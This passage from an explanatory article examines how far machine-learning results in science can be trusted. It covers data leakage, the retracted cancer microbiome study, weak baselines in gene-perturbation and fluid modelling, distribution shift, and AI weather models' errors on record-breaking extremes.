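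Software usually sorts the images in two steps. A model called MegaDetector first finds any animals, without identifying their species, and filters out the empty frames. SpeciesNet then assigns one of more than 2,000 labels. It uses the camera's location and gives a broader group, such as a family, when its confidence in the species is low. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), finding an animal is easier and works well across regions, while identifying its species depends much more on the location.

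Overall accuracy can hide complete failure on some species. *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) tested an existing network on a new set of images, and the network identified 62% of them correctly. It recognised 48 of the 90 species at least 90% of the time but never correctly identified 26 others, probably in many cases because it had not learned them.

Accuracy also tends to fall at new sites. A fixed camera photographs the same trees and rocks thousands of times, so a model can learn to associate a background with an animal. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) noted that none of the earlier studies it reviewed, including one with 94.9% accuracy on images from the Serengeti, had reported results from unseen locations. Its own tests showed that such figures substantially overstate accuracy at a new site.

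Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attributed classification errors to unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. They proposed using a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a small set of local images. *Standing on Open Shoulders* applies a similar approach to British wildlife.

Many ecologists analyse sound recordings with BirdNET, a model from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology. It divides a recording into three-second clips, turns each clip into an image of pitch over time, and gives it a score for each of more than 6,000 species. A recorder that runs for 24 hours produces 28,800 clips. If BirdNET wrongly reported a certain bird in one clip in a thousand, it would report that bird about 29 times a day at a site where it never occurs. Ecologists therefore need to listen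 to a sample of the detections for each species and repeat the check at new sites, where background noise may differ.

### Tracing neurons

To map the connections in a brain, researchers cut it into thousands of very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and align the images. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, imaged about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing more than 200,000 cells and collected about 1.6 petabytes of data. FlyWire, published in 2024, mapped the 139,255 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain.

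A neural network traces each neuron by identifying which parts of neighbouring images belong to the same cell. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives an average of 11.2 hours per neuron for early tracing by hand. At that rate, the fly's brain would have taken nearly 800 years of full-time work. People still spent about 33 person-years correcting the automatic tracing. When the MICrONS results came out, people had fully corrected only a small share of the neurons.

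*ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. Merge errors can do more damage, because a single false join makes all of one neuron's connections appear to belong to another as well. Missing slices and poor alignment cause many of these errors. Proofreaders correct them by rotating the traced shapes on a screen, comparing them with the original images, and joining or cutting the shapes.

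Models can take over some of this work. *Autoproof* (2025) estimates that a large reconstruction takes 50 to 100 person-years of manual work. It describes a system, trained on proofreaders' past corrections, that could let people make 90% of the necessary joins with 20% of the effort. The system also made some joins automatically, which saved about four person-years but raised the share of connections in the map by only 1.3 percentage points.

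### Which mistakes can scientists undo?

Errors are easier to find and correct in brain mapping than in the other three fields. The images remain available for checking, and an error often shows in the shape of the traced cell, such as a neuron with two cell bodies. Labour is the main limit on corrections, so many fixable errors will stay in the maps for years.

Seismologists, too, can reanalyse old data, because monitoring networks archive their continuous recordings. The new Southern California design also rebuilds the region's catalogue for 2020 to 2025. This can find earthquakes missing from the old catalogue, but too late for anyone who needed their locations within minutes. Similarly, when Rubin's software rejects a real supernova, astronomers still have the image, but the supernova may have faded before anyone looks.

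A wildlife project that keeps all its photographs can relabel them later with a better model. If it saves space by deleting the frames that MegaDetector marked as empty, it also loses any photographs of animals that the model missed. Checking a random sample of those frames before deleting the rest would show how common such mistakes are.

The collider is the only one of the four where the loss is always permanent. CMS keeps a random sample of collisions, which can reveal that the trigger is rejecting something common. But as in the Hubble archive search, a random sample is unlikely to include rare events. If an unknown process occurred once in every ten billion crossings, or about 14 times an hour, a sample of ten million would have only a 0.1% chance of containing an example. Physicists can also test the trigger on simulated particles, but only on kinds that someone has already thought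 of.

AXOL1TL and CICADA add little to this risk, because they can only add to the collisions that the other triggers keep. Vami reports that the collisions selected only by these two networks took up less than 1% of the first stage's output. CMS wastes a little storage if either network wrongly selects an ordinary collision, and is no worse off than before 2024 if it overlooks an interesting one.

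## Why do published accuracy figures often fail to hold up?

Forecasters who run a weather model every day soon notice when it goes wrong. But most published models never reach daily use, so the accuracy figure in the paper is often the only evidence that they work. That figure can be far too high even if the researchers set aside test data and reported the result honestly.

The best-documented cause is data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the answer, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Because the test data contain the same relationship, the model scores well on them, but its score drops on new data where the relationship is missing.

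### How the answers leak

Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage, in three groups. One group covers failures to keep the training and test data separate. Some researchers have no test set, or have duplicates of the same item in both sets. Others process the data before splitting it. When one class is rare, for example, researchers often balance the data by generating extra examples from the real ones. If they do this before the split, near-copies of a training example can end up in the test set.

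Published accuracy may also be too high because the model was given inputs it shouldn't have. In one study of high blood pressure, the inputs included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. That makes the prediction trivial, and the information would not be available for a new, undiagnosed patient. Finding this kind of error takes knowledge of the subject, because the code looks correct.

In the remaining group, the test data do not represent the cases the model is meant to handle. A model meant to predict the future may have trained on data from after the test period. One study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but it tested the model on other images of patients from the training set. Another, on diagnosing autism, left out the borderline cases, which are usually the hardest.

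Splitting the data by patient does not always help. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, trained a model to recognise Parkinson's disease from how 133 people walked across a pressure-sensitive walkway, with nobody in both the training and the test data. The model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that a random patient had an 88% chance of scoring above a random person without the disease.

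In one dataset used to detect a disease from walking data, 49 of the 65 patients came from a site with no healthy participants, and 49 of the 68 people without the disease came from a site with no patients. A model given only each person's site reached an AUC of 0.955. At the one site with both groups, the walking model's AUC was 0.67, with an uncertainty range of 0.48 to 0.84 because there were only 35 people. This dataset therefore can't show whether the walking data contain any sign of the disease.

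### An accurate classifier made from random numbers

A textbook example shows how large the effect of a late split can be. It has 50 samples, 25 in each of two classes, and every sample has 5,000 features that are random numbers. The features contain no information about the classes, so any classifier will be wrong about half the time on new samples.

A researcher who doesn't know this picks the 100 features that correlate best with the labels, then uses a simple classifier that gives each sample the label of the most similar training sample. The researcher estimates the error by cross-validation, which means splitting the samples into, say, five groups, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each group has been the test set once. In 50 simulations of this procedure, the average estimated error was 3%.

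Chance alone explains why such good features exist. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{49}$, or 0.14. The best 100 of 5,000 features will therefore have correlations of roughly 0.3 or more, with an average of about 0.35. A feature with that correlation $r$ separates the averages of the two classes by only 0.75 standard deviations, which is little use by itself. But the separations add up across features:

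$$\text{total separation} \approx \sqrt{100}\times\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} \approx 10\times 0.75 = 7.5\ \text{standard deviations}$$

At that distance the two classes hardly overlap.

Cross-validation does not detect the problem because the researcher chose the features using all 50 samples, including those later used as test data. In one held-out group of ten samples, the chosen features had an average correlation with the labels of about 0.28, when it should have been zero. The researcher can fix this by choosing the features again in every round, using only the training groups. The correlations in the held-out group then average about zero, and the estimated error returns to about 50%.

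Dropping features before splitting the data into training and test sets is fairly safe if the researcher chooses them without using the labels, for example by keeping only the 1,000 features that vary most. Kapoor and Narayanan are stricter and count as leakage any preparation step that uses the whole dataset.

### How many papers have the problem

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers in which researchers had checked the machine-learning work in their own field. They found 22 such reviews, covering 17 fields, which together identified 294 papers with errors. They could not search systematically, because fields use different names for the same mistakes. Most of the reviewers had read only the papers, so they would have missed any error that appeared only in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call the total a lower bound.

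The list has since grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 papers affected by leakage, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024.

Neither total gives a failure rate for science as a whole, because a field appears on the list only if somebody looked for errors there and found some. Several entries concern a single flawed paper, while one review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648. Most of the fields are medical. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that this is because medical researchers check one another's work more carefully. They suspect the true number is far higher.

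Some of the reviews do give a rate for the papers they examined, and these rates vary widely:

| Field | Year of review | Papers examined | Papers affected | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging | 2019 | 17 | 17 (100%) | Related items in training and test data |
| Molecular biology | 2012 | 59 | 42 (71%) | Related items in training and test data |
| Genomics | 2022 | 41 | 23 (56%) | Features chosen using the test data |
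| Neuroimaging | 2021 | 122 | 18 (15%) | Related items in training and test data |

A paper with leakage can still reach the right conclusion. To measure how much leakage changes results, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested models on separate data and shared all their code and data. The four with leakage were the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

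Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One had a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Its model's AUC was 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculate that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95. A figure like that may not hold up even if the researchers made no mistakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan also blame researchers' expectations. Researchers tend to assume they have made a mistake when a model does badly, and keep adjusting it, but they are less likely to look for a mistake when it does surprisingly well. Errors that raise the score are therefore more likely to reach publication.

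### The cancer microbiome paper

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues, Nature, 2020) reported that different cancers contain different mixtures of microbes. The team used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large archive of DNA and RNA sequences from cancer patients. Researchers built the archive to study human genes, but samples can also contain microbial DNA. The team compared the sequences that had not matched the human genome with a database of microbial genomes, then trained models to identify the cancer from the microbes.

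The models could distinguish 32 of 33 cancer types from the rest, most with an accuracy of 95–100%. Some worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer. The study helped launch a company, Micronoma, and other papers cited it more than 600 times.

However, some of the microbes made no sense. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) quotes Steven Salzberg, the biologist who also criticised AlphaGenome, as saying that the most important microbe for identifying one adrenal cancer was a virus that infects shrimp.

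In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and found that most of the supposed microbial reads were human. The original filtering, which matched reads to the human genome, had missed between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample. The microbial database included unfinished genomes in which stretches of human DNA had been mislabelled as bacterial, so human reads matched them. In 156 bladder samples, the original analysis found an average of about 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while the reanalysis found an average of 36.

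The data preparation had also leaked information about tumour type into the counts. Before training the models, Poore's team had adjusted the counts to correct for differences in how laboratories process samples. All 79 adrenal tumours originally had a count of zero for the shrimp virus, but after the adjustment, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 of the more than 17,000 other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore use this value to pick out the adrenal tumours, even though the virus had not been detected in any of them.

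To measure this effect, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 kinds of microbe for which every original count was zero, then trained classifiers on the adjusted values. The median classifier found 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others, and 14 of the 32 classifiers matched or beat the published ones. All of this accuracy must have come from the adjustment, because the original counts were identical for every tumour. Held-out test data could not reveal the error because the adjustment had introduced the same pattern into those samples.

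### The reply and the retraction

The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). The team pointed out that it had never given the adjustment software the cancer type. Models trained on unadjusted counts, one sequencing centre at a time, did about as well as models trained on adjusted counts. Only about 1% of the genomes in the database contained human DNA, and removing every affected group of microbes made little difference. The team also applied the critics' method to the whole archive and still found differences between cancers.

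Software that adjusts data using the centre that processed each sample can indirectly mark the cancer type if different centres handled different cancers. This is only a possible explanation, because Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where the adjustment went wrong.

The 1% figure is not very reassuring either. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain that the stray human DNA usually comes from sequences repeated very many times in the human genome, so a single stretch in a bacterial genome can match hundreds of thousands of human reads. The tool that Sepich-Poore and colleagues used to find contaminated genomes also missed some. In another database it found 463, while their own newer tool found 1,106.

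The comparison within single centres is harder to dismiss. It suggests that the counts really differed between cancers, but not that microbes living in the tumours caused the difference.

Nature retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. The retraction notice said expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and their conclusions "no longer supported". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, Knight agreed the retraction was warranted but maintained that the main conclusions were true.

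Ge and colleagues then extended the reanalysis to 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. Half of the original counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. They found microbes with a known link to cancer, including large amounts of human papillomavirus in 50 of 64 cervical tumours, but no evidence of a microbial community in any of the cancers. They suspect that the most common species mostly came from people's skin or from laboratories.

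More than a dozen other studies had used the 2020 data. One claimed to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted it because they could not reproduce their results when they reanalysed their data with an updated method (*Retraction Note*). A little contamination matters less in stool samples because they contain so many microbes, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*.

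### Forest maps and nearby test plots

In ecological mapping, experts disagree about whether a common way of testing models counts as leakage. To estimate how much carbon a forest holds, ecologists measure the trees in sample plots. They then train a model to predict biomass, the total mass of the trees, from satellite images, climate and terrain, and use it to fill in the rest of the map.

In 2020 Pierre Ploton and colleagues investigated why large biomass maps disagree even though their makers report good test results. They trained a typical model on an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass when the test plots were chosen at random, but almost none when they were far from the training plots.

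Nearby forests tend to be alike. If the biomass of neighbouring plots has a correlation of $\rho$, a prediction based only on the neighbour explains a share of the variation equal to

$$R^2 = \rho^2$$

If a forest plot's biomass has a correlation of $\rho = 0.75$ with that of nearby training plots, the nearby values can explain 56% of its variance. Climate and terrain change gradually, so they indicate roughly where a plot is. A model can therefore predict biomass by repeating values from nearby training plots, without learning how the satellite images or the climate relate to the forest. This fails far from any training plot, where $\rho$ is close to zero.

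Ploton's team concluded that mappers should use spatial validation, which keeps the test plots well away from the training plots. Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 that this is the wrong way to judge a map. They argued that a map's accuracy is its average accuracy over every place it covers, and many of those places may be close to a training plot. It is legitimate to use nearby plots to predict those places, so a test that excludes them makes the map look less accurate than it is. In their experiment on biomass mapping, ordinary cross-validation came closer to the true accuracy than spatial validation. Both were inaccurate when the plots were strongly clustered, but spatial validation was worse.

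Random test plots and strict spatial validation can both mislead. Suppose a model explains 56% of the variation in biomass in the 30% of a map that lies close to plots, and none in the rest. If biomass varies equally in both parts, the model explains about 17% of the variation overall. Random test plots would give 56%, because all the plots are in the well-sampled part, and strict spatial validation would give zero.

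Wadoux and colleagues recommend measuring new test plots at places chosen at random from the whole map. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy without any assumptions about how similar neighbouring forests are. But it is expensive, and for most global maps nobody has done it. Because existing plots tend to cluster where researchers can easily work, Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma argued in 2022 that mappers should show where conditions differ too much from the training data for the predictions to be reliable. Carles Milà and colleagues proposed that same year choosing test plots so that their distances from the training data match those of the places on the map.

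The disagreement is partly about what a map is for. Kapoor and Narayanan count related training and test data as leakage unless the scientific claim is about data related in the same way. By that standard, random test plots are fair for a map that fills small gaps between evenly spread plots, but misleading for a forest nobody has surveyed or as evidence that satellite images can measure biomass. Many large maps serve both purposes, and ecologists have not agreed on how to test them when the plots are clustered.

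## Do the models beat simpler methods?

A model can pass a test with no leakage and still not be worth using, because a simpler method may do just as well. Researchers compare the model with a baseline (a simpler or established method for the same job), but a poorly chosen baseline can make almost any model look good.

### Speed at equal accuracy

Comparisons of speed are particularly easy to get wrong. Engineers calculate how air or water flows on a grid, much as conventional weather models do, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. For many standard solvers of two-dimensional flow, the error and the running time depend on the grid spacing $h$ roughly as follows:

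$$\text{error} \propto h^2 \qquad \text{time} \propto \frac{1}{h^3}$$

Suppose a solver reaches an error of 0.01% in 800 seconds, and a neural network reaches an error of 1% in one second. Making the solver's grid ten times coarser raises its error to 1% and cuts its time to 0.8 seconds. The network is therefore 800 times faster than the solver on the original grid, but slightly slower at equal accuracy.

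In a 2024 review, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim looked for weak baselines in papers that used machine learning to solve fluid equations. They accepted a comparison only if both methods were equally accurate or took equally long, and if the standard method was an efficient solver for that problem. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) failed this test. The review also found signs that researchers hold back bad results. Of 232 abstracts, about 95% mentioned only good results, and none mentioned only bad ones. Readers of the 60 papers can't tell how much of the reported advantage is real, although a weak baseline doesn't prove that a network is slow.

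### One neuron for aftershocks

The simpler method used for comparison also has to be a good one. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake from calculated stress changes in the surrounding rock. The network reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a stress rule seismologists commonly used.

The network beat the usual rule, but a year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its performance with a logistic regression that had two adjustable parameters instead of 13,451. They also showed that a simple model could make its predictions from the distance to the fault and the amount the fault had slipped. DeVries's team had already reported that any of three simple measures of stress could account for more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions.

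### Adding the effects of two genes

A longer dispute concerns gene perturbation, in which biologists raise or lower the activity of chosen genes in living cells and measure how much RNA the cells then make from other genes. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Several groups have therefore adapted foundation models, trained on data from millions of cells, to predict the results.

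In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other networks (GEARS and CPA). Their main data came from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The team repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

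One baseline predicts that nothing changes. The other, the additive rule, adds up the separate effects of the two genes:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the expression levels after changing gene A or gene B alone, on a logarithmic scale, and $y_0$ is the level in untreated cells. Subtracting $y_0$ avoids counting the starting level twice. The table applies the rule to invented values for two measured genes, X and Y, on a scale where one unit is a doubling.

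| | Gene X | Gene Y |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| A raised | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| B raised | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Additive prediction for A and B together | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Measured with A and B raised | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The team calculated error as the straight-line distance between the predicted and measured values. In this example, the error is 0.5 for the additive rule and $\sqrt{2.5^2+0.5^2}$, or about 2.5, for the no-change baseline.

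All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule across the 1,000 most active genes, even though the rule uses no data on pairs.

The rule cannot, by definition, predict interactions, in which two genes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The full dataset contained 5,035 interactions, but none of the networks identified them better than the no-change baseline. The networks mostly predicted that a pair would do less than the sum, and when they occasionally predicted more, they were rarely right. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT were the same whichever genes were perturbed.

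The additive rule needs measurements for both genes, so it can't be used for a gene that nobody has perturbed. To test predictions for such genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three other datasets and compared the networks with the average across all perturbations in the training data and with a simple linear model. None of the networks consistently beat either baseline. The most accurate method was a linear model supplied with measured responses from another cell line. Data on perturbed cells seem to be more useful for this task than much larger collections of data on unperturbed cells.

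One objection, in a review on PREreview, was that the preprint barely described how the team had adapted the networks, so poor training might explain the results. The team had asked the models' developers to check its code, which makes a serious mistake less likely. However, three of the five foundation models were not designed for this task, and all the data came from cancer cell lines. Other groups reached similar conclusions, including Wong, Hill and Moccia at the drug company Pfizer, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages performed about as well as established methods across ten datasets.

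### The argument over metrics

Defenders of the networks blame the metrics. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) explains that predicting the average response scores so well because most perturbations affect only a few genes, so the ordinary mean squared error mostly reflects genes that hardly changed.

Suppose 10 genes out of 1,000 change by 2 units. A prediction of no change that is exact for all the others has a mean squared error of 10 × 2² ÷ 1,000 = 0.04. A model that gets all ten right but is off by 0.3 on the other 990 has an error of 0.089. The metric ranks this model lower, although it would be far more useful to a biologist looking for the affected genes. Mejia and colleagues propose a weighted error instead:

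$$\text{WMSE} = \sum_i w_i\,(\text{measured}_i - \text{predicted}_i)^2$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are largest for genes whose levels distinguish this perturbation from the others. If the ten genes together have 90% of the weight, the no-change prediction scores 3.6 and the model scores 0.009.

Another common metric is the correlation between predicted and measured changes from untreated cells. If all perturbed cells differ from untreated cells in some shared way, predicting the average response captures that difference without any information about which gene was perturbed.

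*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, released in October 2025, extends this argument to 14 datasets and 13 metrics. The paper calls a metric well-calibrated if it clearly separates an uninformative prediction from one about as good as the experiment allows. Ordinary squared error and the correlation between predicted and measured changes from untreated cells often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based metrics did better. On the weighted and rank-based metrics, the networks beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive rule.

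This is a good answer to the claim that the networks had learned nothing, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a method, because the average and no-change baselines contain no information about the gene in question. The weights also barely penalise a model that wrongly predicts changes in hundreds of low-weight genes, even though those false leads could waste months of laboratory work. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review that cites benchmarks on both sides, treats the question as open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

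### New tests in 2026

Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found a different fault in how researchers list the genes that a model predicts will change. Researchers often copy the model's single prediction many times and run a significance test as if each copy were a separate cell. The copies have no natural variation, so tiny changes look significant. Under the team's assumptions, comparing 100 copies with 100 untreated cells makes the test statistic about 7.6 times larger without adding any information.

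After allowing for this, the team compared eight methods on six datasets. A random forest, an older technique that averages the predictions of many decision trees, did best overall when given inputs from a database of known gene functions. A random forest given features from scFoundation came second, so a foundation model can be useful as a source of inputs for a simpler one. The team used default settings throughout, and some of the lower-ranked methods might improve with tuning.

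The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, tests such models in an open contest with hidden answers. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not consistently beat naive baselines, and that almost all did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. There was no penalty for scoring below the baseline on that metric, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics. The winning approaches combined deep learning with classical statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes an entry that used a regression model dating from 1970 and finished 15th.

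The second contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict how cell lines would respond when the activity of chosen genes was lowered. The only data they had from those lines came from undisturbed cells, though they could train on any other data. A prediction scored 0 if it did as well as the average response and 1 if it did as well as a repeat of the real experiment.

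*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition entry. An early version simply averaged responses already measured in related cell lines. It scored 0.108 on the public leaderboard, compared with a median of 0.071, and ranked ahead of about 59% of the 1,458 teams.

The best teams went well beyond it. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the final scores, which come from different cell lines from those on the public leaderboard:

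| Place | Team | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.440 | Statistical weighting of earlier experiments, with a large in-house dataset |
| 2 | FlowState | 0.335 | Separate models for the direction and size of changes, with 222 datasets of measured responses |
| 3 | X-team | 0.326 | A foundation model combined with measured responses |

The top five teams all started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. A similar approach had worked best for Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues a year earlier. The teams could draw on earlier experiments on two common cell lines, which covered 298 of the 300 genes. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, used no pretrained foundation model. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, so it is unclear from the contest how much of its lead came from its method and how much from its data.

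Even the leading models did not capture the differences between cell types. When the same gene was perturbed in different cell lines, the responses predicted by the ten best models on the public leaderboard had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured similarity was 0.55. The models also predicted too many changes. Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 significantly altered genes for each perturbation, compared with 22 to 44 in the real experiments.

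The best recent evidence for large networks is *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania. The team trained a language model on 564 million cell profiles. Across 32 tests, the model recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best published model with similarly broad coverage. On genes left out of its training data, its correlation with the measured response was 0.04 to 0.11 higher than that of the average response in four cell lines. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the main comparison does not include the additive rule.

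The best methods now clearly beat the average response on metrics that both sides could accept. It is still unclear whether a large pretrained network adds much when a simpler method has the same measured responses. Until someone tests this, a biologist with relevant measurements from other cells should probably start with those.

### Rainfall and linear pattern scaling

Climate emulators face a similar rival in linear pattern scaling, which assumes that local climate changes in proportion to the global average temperature:

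$$\Delta T_{\text{local}} = b \times \Delta T_{\text{global}}$$

Researchers estimate $b$ for each place from existing simulations. If $b$ is 2 somewhere in the Arctic and the world warms by 1.5 °C, the method predicts 3 °C of warming there.

In 2025 Björn Lütjens and colleagues tried a linear emulator of this kind on ClimateBench, a standard test on which deep networks had performed best. It beat ClimaX, a foundation model with about 100 million parameters, on three of the four variables, including temperature and rainfall. The rainfall result was surprising because rainfall does not respond linearly to warming.

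Noise in the benchmark explains this result. Rainfall varies a lot by chance, even over decades, and the benchmark averaged only three simulations for each emissions path, so the networks partly fitted the chance variation. When the team averaged 50 simulations, a deep-learning emulator predicted rainfall better than pattern scaling, but pattern scaling still predicted temperature better.

### Where learned models have won

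Learned models have also beaten strong rivals in tests their developers did not control. Google DeepMind's hurricane model had smaller track errors than the official forecast at most lead times in 2025. DeepVariant won an accuracy award in a 2016 US government contest in which entrants could not see the answers.

Protein structure prediction is the clearest case of a model beating other methods. In CASP, a contest held every two years, specialist teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score is the percentage of amino acids placed within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of every other entry.

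AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 structures from a public archive. Its rivals could use the same archive, so its lead is much better evidence for its method than Illumina's lead is for Illumina's. Gene-perturbation researchers have no comparable archive, and FlowState required reconciling results from 128 studies that used different laboratory methods and even different names for the same genes.

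## What happens when new data differ from the training data?

A model that beats a strong baseline on one dataset can lose to it on another, usually because of distribution shift. There are two kinds of distribution shift, and they need different remedies.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links an input to its answer stays the same. This happened when lens finders trained on simulated images were applied to real Euclid images. It also happens when wildlife classifiers are used at new sites, where the background is unfamiliar but the correct label for a fox is still "fox". In concept shift, the rule changes, so the same input has a different answer.

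*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of concept shift from gene-silencing experiments. The team trained simple models on the amount of each RNA in a cell line on day 2, with a label based on how that RNA's level changed between day 2 and day 7. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.44 within the same cell line and 0.40 when the training data came from another cell line. When the team gave the day-2 model the amounts from day 7, the correlation fell to 0.01, and more day-2 data would not have prevented this. The choice of label probably explains part of the drop, because an RNA that is abundant on day 2 has further to fall, while one that is abundant on day 7 has often just risen.

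### Reweighting the training data

Covariate shift has a standard correction. Each training example gets a weight equal to how common its input $x$ is in the new data, divided by how common it is in the training data:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Suppose 90% of the galaxies in a training set are bright and 10% are faint, while a new survey has equal numbers of each. To match the new survey, each bright galaxy gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each faint one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of bright galaxies and 20% of faint ones, its error is 3.8% on the original mix and 11% after weighting, which is the error it would have on the new survey.

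The correction makes the estimate noisier because it relies heavily on a few examples. The effective number of examples is roughly $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each example, so 1,000 galaxies weighted in this way give about as precise an estimate as 360 unweighted ones.

If the new survey also contains very faint galaxies and the training set has none, the formula divides by zero. Reweighting cannot help, because there are no examples to weight. Models that agree on all the training data may disagree about the very faint galaxies, as with projections of a much warmer climate.

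### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is a good test of this problem because, by definition, nothing as extreme has been recorded at that place before. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system.

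For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, the team found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979–2017. They counted any value beyond those limits in the test year as a record. A January afternoon can therefore set a heat record even if July is always hotter in that cell.

The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked, so they hardly affect an average score. They are also far from independent, because a heatwave like the one in Siberia that year breaks records in many neighbouring cells at once.

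Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The result was the same for 2018.

The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Their temperature forecasts were too low in record heat and too high in record cold, as if each place had a soft limit near its past extremes. HRES showed much less of this.

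Judging models only on events that turned out to be extreme is known to reward those that predict extremes too often. A model that forecast a heatwave every day would do very well on a test made up of heatwaves. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms, and HRES still performed better. In a separate test, they compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast using only cases in which both had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate.

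The study covers only two test years, leaves out rainfall, and uses older models that each produce a single forecast. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 had trained on data up to 2019, so some of the "records" may not have been records relative to its training data.

### Why a good forecast can miss a record

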